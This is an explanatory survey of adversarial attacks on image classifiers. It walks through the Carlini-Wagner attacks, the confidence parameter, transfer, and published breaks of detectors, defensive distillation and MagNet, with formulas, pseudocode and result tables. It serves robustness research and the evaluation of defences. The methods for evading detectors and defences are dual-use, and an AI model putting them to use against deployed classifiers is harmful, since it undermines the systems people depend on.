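The L2 attack, which most papers mean by "Carlini-Wagner", looks for the perturbation δ with the smallest L2 length that makes the network give an image x the target class t. Like the L-BFGS attack, it replaces the condition on the network's answer with a penalty. Carlini and Wagner use a function f that is zero or negative when the network answers t and positive otherwise, and add it to the distance:

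minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The trade-off constant c sets how heavily the attack penalises failing to reach the target. At c = 0 there is no penalty, so the best solution is the unchanged image. The attack minimises the squared distance because it is easier to differentiate near zero and, when reaching the target is a strict requirement, has its minimum at the same image as the unsquared distance.

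For f they chose the gap between the target's logit and the highest of the others:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, 0 )

If an image of a 3 has a logit of 9 for "3", 4 for the target "8" and less for every other digit, f is 5. It falls as the gap between the two logits narrows, and stays at zero once "8" has the highest logit. After that, only the distance term affects the search. Reducing it moves the image back towards the original, so the search settles near the boundary between the two classes. In the full formula, the minimum of f is −κ instead of 0, and a confidence κ above 0 makes the attack continue until the target's logit is highest by that margin. The 2016 comparison with other attacks used κ = 0.

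### Why the attack uses logits

Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for f on 1,000 random MNIST cases. In the table, F is a probability, Z is a logit, and i is the highest-scoring class other than t. "Softplus" is log(1 + exp(·)), a smooth version of max(·, 0). The results use random targets and the attack's final method of keeping pixels valid.

| Misclassification term | Mean distance, successes only | Success rate |
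|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| Probability gap, max(Fᵢ − Fₜ, 0) | 3.22 | 44% |
| Softplus of the probability gap | 3.47 | 44% |
| Shortfall from one half, max(0.5 − Fₜ, 0) | 4.03 | 55% |
| A logarithm of Fₜ | 3.58 | 100% |
| Logit gap, max(Zᵢ − Zₜ, 0) | 3.47 | 100% |
| Softplus of the logit gap | 3.53 | 100% |

The probability gap has the smallest mean distance, but that mean excludes the 56% of cases in which the attack failed. Among the terms that always succeeded, the logit gap did best. The paper describes cross-entropy as the worst of the seven terms, which seems inconsistent with its table, where cross-entropy never failed and three other terms failed about half the time.

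The distances in this test are also much larger than in the paper's main comparison, where the same attack averages 1.76 on MNIST. They are roughly the squares of the distances in that comparison, so the table probably reports the squared distance that the attack minimises. If so, the 25% difference between the table's figures means that cross-entropy produced perturbations about 12% longer than the logit gap did.

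The failures occur because a single value of c has to suit the whole search. Carlini and Wagner moved images in a straight line from the original to the adversarial example and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the original image and steep near the boundary. They give slopes of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. The value of c has to be about a million to move the image at all. Near the boundary, that value is hundreds of thousands of times too large, so the distance term has almost no effect on the optimiser's steps. When they tested the shortfall from one half, the average c was 10⁶. The slope of the logit gap changes much less along the way, so one moderate c works throughout.

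Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. Apart from its sign, the slope of −log Fₜ is the slope of Fₜ divided by Fₜ. When Fₜ is tiny, both numbers are tiny, but their ratio need not be. A different disadvantage of cross-entropy is that it never reaches zero, so the attack can still lower it by making the model more confident in the target class, even after the model already predicts that class.

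Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, acknowledges two of the seven printed formulas are wrong and suggests this may be why other terms worked better. The cross-entropy formula appears to be one of them, because minimising it as printed would make the target less likely. The test is good evidence for using logits instead of raw probabilities, but weaker evidence against cross-entropy.

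Users can easily undo this choice by accident. The instructions for the attack's code, *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016), specify a model that returns its scores without softmax. If a user supplies probabilities instead, the attack uses the probability gap rather than the logit gap, and the probability gap failed in 56% of cases.

### Keeping pixels valid

Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of keeping every pixel between 0 and 1:

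- Projected descent takes a step and then clips any pixel that has left the range. Clipping interferes with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because it changes the image without their taking account of it.
- Clipped descent lets the variable leave the range and clips it only inside f. A pixel that has gone too far then has no slope in f to bring it back.
- A change of variables makes invalid pixels impossible.

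The attack uses the change of variables. For each pixel it introduces an unrestricted number w and sets

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, a w of 2 gives 0.98, and a w of −3 gives 0.002. The optimiser can move w freely in either direction. The complete problem, with no constraint left, is

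minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c·f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

Pure black and pure white pixels would need an infinite w, so the implementation shrinks the range very slightly before converting the image. With the scaling in the attack's published code (Carlini, 2016, *l2_attack.py*), a black pixel starts at a w of about −7.6. Most of an MNIST image is black, so most of its pixels start where the slope of tanh is tiny, which also shrinks the gradient for w. The optimiser, Adam, partly compensates by setting a separate step size for each variable from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient.

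The tanh change of variables brought little or no gain in quality. With the logit gap and random targets, the mean distance was 3.47, compared with 3.41 for projected descent and 4.11 for clipped descent. Adam found solutions no better than those from plain gradient descent or gradient descent with momentum, but it found them much faster. Carlini recalls that Adam, the long runs, the search for c and the change of variables each improved the attack by something like 5%. He now considers the attack too complicated and PGD better because it is simpler.

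### Searching for the trade-off constant

The attack stops before it reaches the target if c is too small, and changes the image more than necessary if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner ran it on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. It rarely succeeded below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the distance from the original image grew. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of that given by the best c for the same image in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

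The pseudocode below follows Carlini's code, apart from the last line, which comes from the paper.

```
best = none;  low = 0;  high = unknown;  c = 0.001
repeat 9 times:
    choose w so that ½(tanh(w) + 1) = x
    repeat 10,000 times:
        x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)
        gap = max(highest logit except t − logit of t, −κ)
        if the network answers t (by the margin κ)
           and x′ is closer to x than best is:
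            best = x′
        take one Adam step on w to reduce ‖x′ − x‖² + c·gap
    if any x′ in this round reached t:  high = c
    otherwise:                          low = c
    if high is known:  c = (low + high) / 2
    otherwise:         c = 10·c
round best to 8-bit pixel values
```

The attack checks the image at every step and keeps the successful one closest to the original, so it doesn't matter if the last image in a round fails to fool the classifier.

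A simple model shows what the search does. Suppose that the target starts 3 logits behind and gains 4 logits for each unit of L2 distance, so it draws level at a distance of 0.75. For a perturbation of length d, the attack minimises

d² + c·max(3 − 4d, 0)

Until the target's score equals the leading score, the slope of this expression is 2d − 4c, so the search stops at d = 2c. It reaches the boundary only if 2c is at least 0.75, so c must be at least 0.375. The attack isn't given this minimum in advance and has to find it.

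| Round | c | Distance reached | Gap left | Result | Next c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.992 | fails | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.92 | fails | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | fails | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | succeeds | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0 | succeeds | 0.325 |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.65 | 0.4 | fails | 0.4375 |
| 7 | 0.4375 | 0.75 | 0 | succeeds | 0.381 |
| 8 | 0.381 | 0.75 | 0 | succeeds | 0.353 |
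| 9 | 0.353 | 0.706 | 0.175 | fails | – |

In round 6, for example, the attack stops at a distance of 2 × 0.325 = 0.65, where the target is still 3 − 4 × 0.65 = 0.4 logits behind. The lower limit becomes 0.325, the upper limit stays at 0.55, and round 7 uses their midpoint. After nine rounds, the attack has narrowed the threshold to between 0.353 and 0.381.

All the successful rounds in this model end at the same distance, because there is only one direction to move in. A real image has hundreds or thousands of directions. With a large c, the first steps go wherever the gap closes fastest, and the optimiser may then settle further from the original than necessary. Because gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution like this, the paper also recommends starting from several random points near the image. Carlini's code starts each round from the original image only.

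### Rounding to real pixel values

The optimiser treats brightness as continuous, but an 8-bit image stores only whole brightness levels. Rounding hardly affects an FGSM example with ε = 0.1, which moves pixels by about 25 levels. But a Carlini-Wagner perturbation on CIFAR-10 has an average length of 0.33 over 3,072 values, or a root mean square of about 1.5 levels per value. Rounding errors would typically have a length of about 0.06, and they can easily move an example that sits just across the decision boundary back over it.

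Carlini and Wagner round each value to the nearest level and check the label again. If the rounded image no longer fools the classifier, they change one pixel value at a time until it does, which never failed in their tests. They report all their success rates for rounded images. An evaluation that skips this step may count examples that an ordinary image file cannot store.

### The L0 and L-infinity versions

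The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack calls the L2 attack repeatedly and eliminates pixels:

1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of f at the adversarial example. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to closing the gap.
3. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value.
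4. Run the L2 attack again on the pixels that remain free, starting from the previous solution.
5. Stop when the L2 attack fails, and return the last success.

Freezing the pixel with the smallest change would be simpler, but it left 1.5 times as many changed pixels. The final set is minimal only in that the attack could not remove another pixel from it, and a different order of elimination might have led to a smaller set. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them.

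The L-infinity distance does have a gradient almost everywhere, but it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the penalty pushes down the first and ignores the second. The next step may raise the second above the first, and the search can swing between them without making progress. Carlini and Wagner use a threshold τ and penalise every change that exceeds it:

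minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. It stops when it can no longer get every change below τ. Reaching 0.16, a typical result on MNIST, takes about 17 reductions, and reaching 0.013 on CIFAR-10 takes about 41.

The L0 and L-infinity versions both choose c by starting very low and doubling it until the attack succeeds.

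### The 2016 comparison

Carlini and Wagner trained networks with the same architectures as the distillation study, reaching 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and counted an attack as a success if the network put the altered image in the target class, whatever its distance from the original. To make the comparison fair to FGSM, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. They did the same for iterative gradient sign, their name for the basic iterative method, with steps of 1/256. The table gives the mean distance for random targets, with the success rate in brackets.

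| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.76 (100%) | 0.33 (100%) |
| L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) |
| L-infinity | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) |
| L0 | Carlini-Wagner | 16 (100%) | 13 (100%) |
| L0 | JSMA, using probabilities | 45 (100%) | 110 (100%) |
| L0 | JSMA, using logits | 56 (100%) | 58 (100%) |

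FGSM failed on about half the images even with a free choice of ε. Changing ε only changes how far the image moves along the one direction FGSM computes, so no ε will work if that path never enters the target class. With the hardest target for each image, FGSM succeeded on none of the MNIST images and 1% of the CIFAR-10 images. Its average distances also make it look better than it is, because they cover only the images on which it succeeded.

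The paper compares its L2 attack with DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary. DeepFool is untargeted, so the fair comparison is with Carlini-Wagner's result for the easiest target class for each image. Carlini-Wagner's average L2 distortion was 1.36 on MNIST, against 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 0.85. About a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images need no change in this test because the network already misclassifies them. The paper says its L0 and L2 attacks reduce distortion by a factor of 2 to 10, but the factor for L2 on MNIST is about 1.6.

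The abstract also states that the new attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones, but the results contain an exception. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign averaged an L-infinity distance of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for Carlini-Wagner, and both always succeeded. Part of the difference may arise because Carlini-Wagner lowers its threshold by 10% at a time, so it can stop somewhat above the smallest distance it could have reached. Even where Carlini-Wagner achieved a smaller L-infinity distance than iterative gradient sign, the margin was usually narrow. Its large advantages were over FGSM and over earlier L2 and L0 attacks.

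On ImageNet, the L2 attack reached random targets on all 1,000 photographs at an average distance of 0.96. The paper says that its L-infinity attack can produce any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which is one brightness level. The average untargeted distance was 0.004, or about one level, and FGSM achieved the same figure. But the attack needed more than one level on average for random targets (0.006) and for the least likely class (0.01).

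Another experiment started from a completely black image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each digit. In an earlier study that used JSMA, people could recognise a 0, 2, 3 or 5 in the resulting images. With the new attacks, none of the digits was recognisable. The digits had been visible in the earlier study because JSMA, a weaker attack, made larger changes, so they were not evidence that an image must look like a digit for the network to classify it as one.

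### What the attack costs

Carlini and Wagner do not publish exact timings because they had written their L2 attack and FGSM to process many images at once, but not their other two attacks or JSMA. They argue that "an unfair comparison is worse than no comparison". They roughly estimate that the L0 attack is 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA, and that the L2 and L-infinity attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

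These ratios depend on the code, so they don't measure the relative number of gradient calculations. In the test of the seven misclassification terms, each case used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient calculations, while FGSM at a fixed ε takes one. Much of that work was unnecessary, because Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. A few minutes per image is fast enough for an attacker but too slow for adversarial training, as L-BFGS was. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives this as a reason for developing a faster minimum-norm attack.

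### The direct attack on distilled networks

The new attack avoids the problem that made earlier attacks fail by using the logits, before softmax can round anything to zero, and by comparing the target class's logit only with the largest of the others. If distillation multiplies every logit by 100, f also becomes 100 times larger, but the search can compensate with a c one hundredth as large.

Carlini and Wagner distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at T = 100 and attacked them with all three versions of their attack. Every version succeeded on every image. The table compares the average distances for random targets on the distilled networks with those on the ordinary networks.

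| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation raised the L2 and L-infinity distances by about 80%. The protection was still slight in absolute terms, since an L2 distance of 0.60 is a root-mean-square change of less than three brightness levels per value.

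Higher distillation temperatures made JSMA fail more often without moving adversarial examples any further from the original inputs. In the 2015 tests, JSMA's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to about 25% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same rapid fall when they reran JSMA on networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. With their L2 attack, however, the correlation between temperature and mean distance was only −0.05.

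L-BFGS works again on a distilled network if the attacker divides the logits by T or replaces cross-entropy with the logit gap. FGSM still fails when the logits are divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner write that they cannot explain why. Gradients that vanish through rounding therefore do not fully explain FGSM's low success rate on distilled networks, but the direct attack shows that this low rate was not evidence of robustness either.

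A follow-up to the original defence, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), accepts that attackers can evade defensive distillation and proposes a revised version.

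## 2016 to 2018: the confidence parameter, transfer and tests of detectors

Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network that transferred to the distilled one, meaning that they fooled it too. Examples that only just fool the first network often fail on the second, so the method depends on the confidence parameter κ, which sets how far past the decision boundary the attack goes.

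### What κ does

With κ included, the misclassification term of the Carlini-Wagner attack is

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Suppose the target class t has a logit of 3 and the runner-up has a logit of 2, so the runner-up's logit minus the target's is −1. At κ = 0, f is max(−1, 0) = 0, so the attack stops widening the gap and settles near the boundary. At κ = 5, f is max(−1, −5) = −1 and can fall further, so the attack keeps widening the gap until the target leads by 5, for example with logits of 7 and 2.

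A gap between two logits fixes the ratio of their probabilities. Softmax divides the exponential of every logit by the same sum, which cancels out:

Fₜ / Fᵢ = exp(Zₜ − Zᵢ) ≥ exp(κ)

A successful example at κ = 5 therefore makes the target at least 148 times as probable as any other class. With ten classes, the target's probability is lowest when the other nine tie, which gives a minimum of exp(κ) / (exp(κ) + 9).

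| κ | Target's probability divided by any other class's, at least | Target's probability with ten classes, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 5 | 148 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% |
| 20 | 490 million | 99.999998% |

When κ is about 20 or higher, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the target class's probability to exactly 1, so the probabilities no longer distinguish a stronger example from a weaker one, but the logits still do.

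Raising κ also makes the perturbation larger. In the simple model used earlier to illustrate the search for c, the target starts 3 logits behind and gains 4 logits per unit of L2 distance. A lead of κ therefore requires a distance of (3 + κ)/4, which is 0.75 at κ = 0, 2 at κ = 5 and 5.75 at κ = 20.

### Transfer between networks

To test whether confidence helps transfer, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks of the same design on separate halves of the training data. They attacked the first network at values of κ from 0 to 40 and measured what share of the resulting examples also fooled the second. The share rose linearly up to κ = 20, where it levelled off near 100%. They repeated the test with a second network trained by defensive distillation at a temperature of 100. Transfer again rose with κ but reached 100% only at κ = 40.

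Two networks trained on different data have slightly different boundaries between a 3 and an 8. An example made at κ = 0 stops at the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary may lie a little further on. A large κ usually takes the image past both. The distilled network needed twice the κ because the images had to go further past the ordinary network's boundary before nearly all of them crossed the distilled network's. Its inflated logits do not explain the difference, because the attack measures κ on the ordinary network.

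Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran a similar test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, using two undefended MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data. Examples that transferred 98% of the time had a mean L2 distance of 5.1, compared with about 2.05 for examples that only had to fool the network they were made on.

The 2016 paper recommends testing any new defence with high-confidence examples made on an undefended model, as well as with a direct attack. This transfer test works even if the defence leaves the attacker no usable gradient. It also reflects what an attacker would do, since they don't need to attack a difficult model directly if examples from an easy one work on it.

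### Ten detectors

Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples. Others try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Examples made at κ = 0 are a poor test of the second approach because they lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any processing may move them back across it, including processing that an attacker could easily allow for.

One defence in the 2017 detector study blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3×3 block. It restored the correct answer for 80% of low-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples, which the study defines as those made at κ = 0. High-confidence examples survived blurring, but only with three times the distortion. But an attacker can treat the blur as part of the network and compute gradients through it, because averaging is the same operation as an extra convolutional layer. When Carlini and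 Wagner did this, the mean distance to an adversarial example was no larger than on the undefended network.

The study covers ten detection methods from seven papers. Three use a second neural network, three use principal component analysis, two use other statistical tests, and two blur the image or add randomness to the classifier. The attacks are all targeted and minimise L2 distance. Carlini and Wagner considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

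- An attacker with no knowledge of the detector attacks the undefended classifier.
- An attacker with full knowledge has the detector's parameters and attacks the detector and classifier together.
- An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detector's design but not its parameters, trains a substitute on separate data, and relies on transfer.

The table gives results for five of the methods. The last column shows the mean L2 distance that an attacker with full knowledge needs to fool both the classifier and the detector, compared with the distance needed on the undefended network.

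| Detection method | Data | FGSM and JSMA examples detected | Carlini-Wagner examples detected, no knowledge | L2 distance, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | nearly 100% | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | nearly 100% | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
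| Random dropout | MNIST | 96% | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Density of training images in the last hidden layer | MNIST | – | most, no figure given | 2.05 → 3.81 |

The third row shows that a weak baseline can make a detector look much better than it is. The detector was almost perfect against FGSM and JSMA, but against Carlini-Wagner it missed a fifth of the examples and rejected more than a quarter of genuine images. The first two rows show that a strong baseline isn't enough either. Those detectors caught nearly all Carlini-Wagner examples made without knowledge of them, but an attacker who knew about them needed only about 10% more distortion to evade them.

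To attack a classifier and a separate detection network together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial". If D is the detector's score, positive for a suspected adversarial example, the logit of the extra class is

(D + 1) × (largest of the ten ordinary logits)

If the largest ordinary logit is 9, a D of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 13.5, so the combined network chooses that class, while a D of −0.2 gives it only 7.2 and the network chooses an ordinary class. The standard attack can then run on the combined network with one of the ten ordinary classes as its target, and any successful example fools both the classifier and the detector. The formula also keeps the new logit on roughly the same scale as the others, so a single trade-off constant c works throughout the search.

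This method failed against the dropout detector, which still caught 60% of the examples. The detector runs the classifier 30 times with different units switched off and rejects images on which the outputs vary too much. Because it measures variation in the probabilities, no single value of c suited the whole search, the same problem that affects misclassification terms based on probabilities. Carlini and Wagner instead fixed several random versions of the network and added up the logit gap on each, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. They consider this detector the only one of the ten that they did not completely break, since on CIFAR-10 it raised the necessary distance about fivefold, to 1.1.

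High-confidence examples helped most when the attacker had limited knowledge. For the detector that reads inner layers, moving from low-confidence to high-confidence examples raised the transfer rate between two trained copies from 84% to 98%, with 28% more distortion. For the dropout detector, the rate rose from 90% to 98%, with 15% more distortion. The paper does not give the κ used for these high-confidence examples, so another researcher cannot match their strength from the text alone.

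### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines a detector with a step that removes perturbations. Both use autoencoders, networks trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on genuine images reconstructs them well and unfamiliar images badly, so MagNet rejects an image that differs too much from its reconstruction. Otherwise, a "reformer" passes the reconstruction to the classifier in place of the original. On CIFAR-10, further detectors compare the classifier's probabilities for the image and for its reconstruction.

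Meng and Chen made untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples against the undefended classifier, with κ from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. They counted the defence as successful if it rejected an example or classified it correctly. By this measure, it succeeded on over 99% of MNIST examples at every κ, and on over 80% of CIFAR-10 examples.

On CIFAR-10 the defense's success rate was lowest in the middle of the range, so tests at only κ = 0 and κ = 100 would have missed its weakest point. At low κ the examples are close to genuine images, and the reformer usually restores the right answer. At high κ the perturbation is large enough to trigger the detectors. In between, the reformer has begun to fail and the detectors don't yet work well.

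The paper also considers an attacker who knows MagNet's design but not its parameters. Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders, made CIFAR-10 examples against one, and classified them with either the same one or another. Accuracy was almost always above 90% when the two autoencoders differed and about zero when they were the same. They removed the detectors for this test because the standard attack handles only one network. They used κ = 0 because high-confidence examples would have been unfair to a defence without detectors. This was fair to the defence, but examples made with κ = 0 are the least likely to transfer.

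Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, gave this attacker a better method. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for one perturbation that worked on all of them:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·(sum of logit gaps after each reformer) + d·(sum of excesses over each detector's threshold)

The search chooses both c and d. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 1 to improve transfer. They also made their own detectors stricter than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of genuine images instead of 0.1%, so that examples would pass the real detectors with some margin. They did not tune κ or the number of autoencoders. Against a MagNet with different autoencoders, the attack reached its random target on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The mean L2 distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

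A κ of 1 is much smaller than the 40 and 100 that MagNet had withstood. The attack succeeded mainly because it took the defence into account. A perturbation that fools 32 autoencoders is likely to fool another. The same paper attacked APE-GAN, another network trained to remove perturbations, by computing gradients through it. That attack worked on every image with κ = 0. The cleaned images were further from the originals than the adversarial examples were, at mean distances of 5.8 and 4.3 respectively.

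Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, returned to the attacker who knows nothing of the defence. They compared Carlini-Wagner with the elastic-net attack, which adds one term to the same objective:

minimise c·f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β·‖x′ − x‖₁

The last part is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. When β = 0, the attack is the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. When β is positive, each step resets any pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value and shrinks every other change by β. The perturbation therefore concentrates on the pixels that matter most.

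Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, using MagNet's ranges of κ in steps of 5, and reported the best κ for each attack.

| Data | Carlini-Wagner success | Elastic-net success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% (κ = 15) | 90.2% (κ = 15) |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% (κ = 20) | 79.8% (κ = 15) |

All four best values of κ lie between 15 and 20, where neither the reformer nor the detectors work well. A MagNet that resists Carlini-Wagner at every κ can therefore still be vulnerable to a closely related attack. Changes that improved the defence against Carlini-Wagner did not always help against the elastic-net attack, whose best success rate rose to 93.7% with larger autoencoders on CIFAR-10.

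The comparison has weaknesses. The elastic-net perturbations were larger than Carlini-Wagner's, with a reported mean L2 distance of 2.80 against 1.48 on MNIST. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, since raising κ also enlarges Carlini-Wagner perturbations and did not make that attack more successful. The reported L1 distances cannot be right, because an L1 distance is never smaller than the L2 distance and the paper gives 0.43 for the same MNIST examples. Lu and colleagues also could not reproduce MagNet's published performance and trained their own version. Carlini-Wagner fooled this version on up to 52% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with less than 20% in the original tests.

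### Choosing and reporting κ

The values in use during these years ranged from 0 to 100, depending on the purpose of the test.

| Test | κ | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, comparison of attacks | 0 | Smallest perturbation |
| Carlini and Wagner, transfer | 0 to 40 | Finding where transfer levels off |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD with the logit gap as its loss | 50 | High confidence within a fixed ε |
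| Meng and Chen, attacker unaware of MagNet | 0–40 (MNIST), 0–100 (CIFAR-10) | Varying the attack's strength |
| Meng and Chen, attacker with a similar autoencoder | 0 | Testing the reformer alone |
| Carlini and Wagner, attack on MagNet | 1 | Better transfer |
| Lu and colleagues | 0–40 (MNIST), 0–100 (CIFAR-10) | Comparing two attacks |

Mądry and colleagues used only the logit gap from the Carlini-Wagner attack, maximising misclassification with PGD inside the ε-box, once in the ordinary form and once with κ = 50. They call 50 a high confidence but do not explain why they chose it. In a fixed-budget attack the exact value matters little, because the objective has no distance term and a large κ cannot push the perturbation beyond ε. κ also makes little difference to a direct attack, which succeeds once the gap passes zero. On their PGD-trained MNIST network, accuracy was 94.0% under the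 ordinary form and 93.9% with κ = 50. When they made the examples on a separately trained copy, so that transfer mattered, accuracy was 97.0% under the ordinary form and 96.4% with κ = 50.

In a minimum-norm attack, the same κ can have different effects on different models, because κ is measured in logits and networks differ in the size of their logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change which class the network predicts. In the simple model above, the target would then start 300 logits behind and gain 400 per unit of distance. A lead of 5, which took a distance of 2 before, would take only 0.76, barely past the boundary at 0.75. The attacker would need κ = 500 to go as far as κ = 5 did on the original network. Distillation at a temperature of 100 increases logits by about this factor, so the same κ gives much weaker examples on a distilled network than on an ordinary one.

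Logits also differ between ordinary networks. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, plotted the winning logits of correctly classified images and found different distributions for different datasets and classes. The distributions were also very different for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two networks trained on ImageNet.

Setting κ too high can make an example easier to detect. When Ozbulak and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner at κ = 40 against ResNet-50, the target's probability reached 100% within a few steps, but its logit kept rising beyond anything a genuine image produces. They propose rejecting any image whose winning logit exceeds a threshold for its class:

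threshold = Q₃ + k·(Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of that logit over correctly classified training images. A k of 2.2 on MNIST and 4.9 on CIFAR-10 was large enough to accept every genuine image. An attacker who knows about the threshold can keep the logits below it, as Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge, by using a smaller κ.

On some models, an attack cannot reach a high κ. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, pass the logits through a sigmoid or tanh function before softmax. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1 and tanh outputs between −1 and 1, so one class can lead another by at most 1 with sigmoid or 2 with tanh. Carlini's code accepts an example only if it has the full margin κ, so at κ = 5 it would report failure on every image, even if the model misclassified all of them.

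Tuna and colleagues avoided this problem by using κ = 0 on MNIST, and the attack still succeeded on only about 0.1% of images at an L2 limit of 2.70, compared with 100% on an ordinary network. But their method works by driving the gradients to zero, so the figure is weak evidence of robustness. Both functions are increasing, so the class with the largest input also has the largest output. An attacker could therefore remove the function and run the attack on its inputs. The paper does not report this test.

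These problems are reasons to report results over a range of κ rather than at one value. The range should start at 0 and continue until transfer levels off or the perturbation becomes too large to count as slight, so it will depend on the model. Reporting the mean perturbation size at each κ shows how much larger the perturbations were when success rose, and makes results on models with different logit scales easier to compare. The drawback is the extra computation, since the attack must be run in full for every κ. Lu and colleagues used nine values of c with 1,000 steps each, so their 21 values of κ on CIFAR-10 required up to 189,000 gradient calculations per image.

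## 2018: AdvGAN, a network trained to produce the perturbation

The Carlini-Wagner attack starts from scratch on every image. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, instead put the computation into training a neural network. After training, the network takes an image it has never seen and outputs a perturbation in one pass, without computing any gradients. They named the attack AdvGAN because it adapts a generative adversarial network (GAN).

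### The generator, the discriminator and the target model

A GAN is a pair of networks trained to produce realistic images. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. Training alternates between them, so the discriminator gets better at telling real images from generated ones and the generator gets better at producing images that the discriminator rates as real. In "GAN", the word "adversarial" refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.

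AdvGAN's generator, G, takes an original image x instead of random numbers and outputs a perturbation G(x) of the same size. The altered image x + G(x) goes to two networks. The discriminator, D, estimates whether this image is an original, and the target model, f, classifies it. The target model is the classifier under attack, and its parameters stay fixed while G and D learn.

The misclassification loss measures how far the target model is from answering the chosen class t:

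L_adv = average of ℓ(x + G(x), t)

Here ℓ can be any classification loss. Xiao and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner logit gap with κ = 0. AdvGAN can also run untargeted attacks, which push images away from their correct class, but the paper concentrates on targeted ones.

The realism loss comes from the original GAN:

L_GAN = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(x + G(x)))

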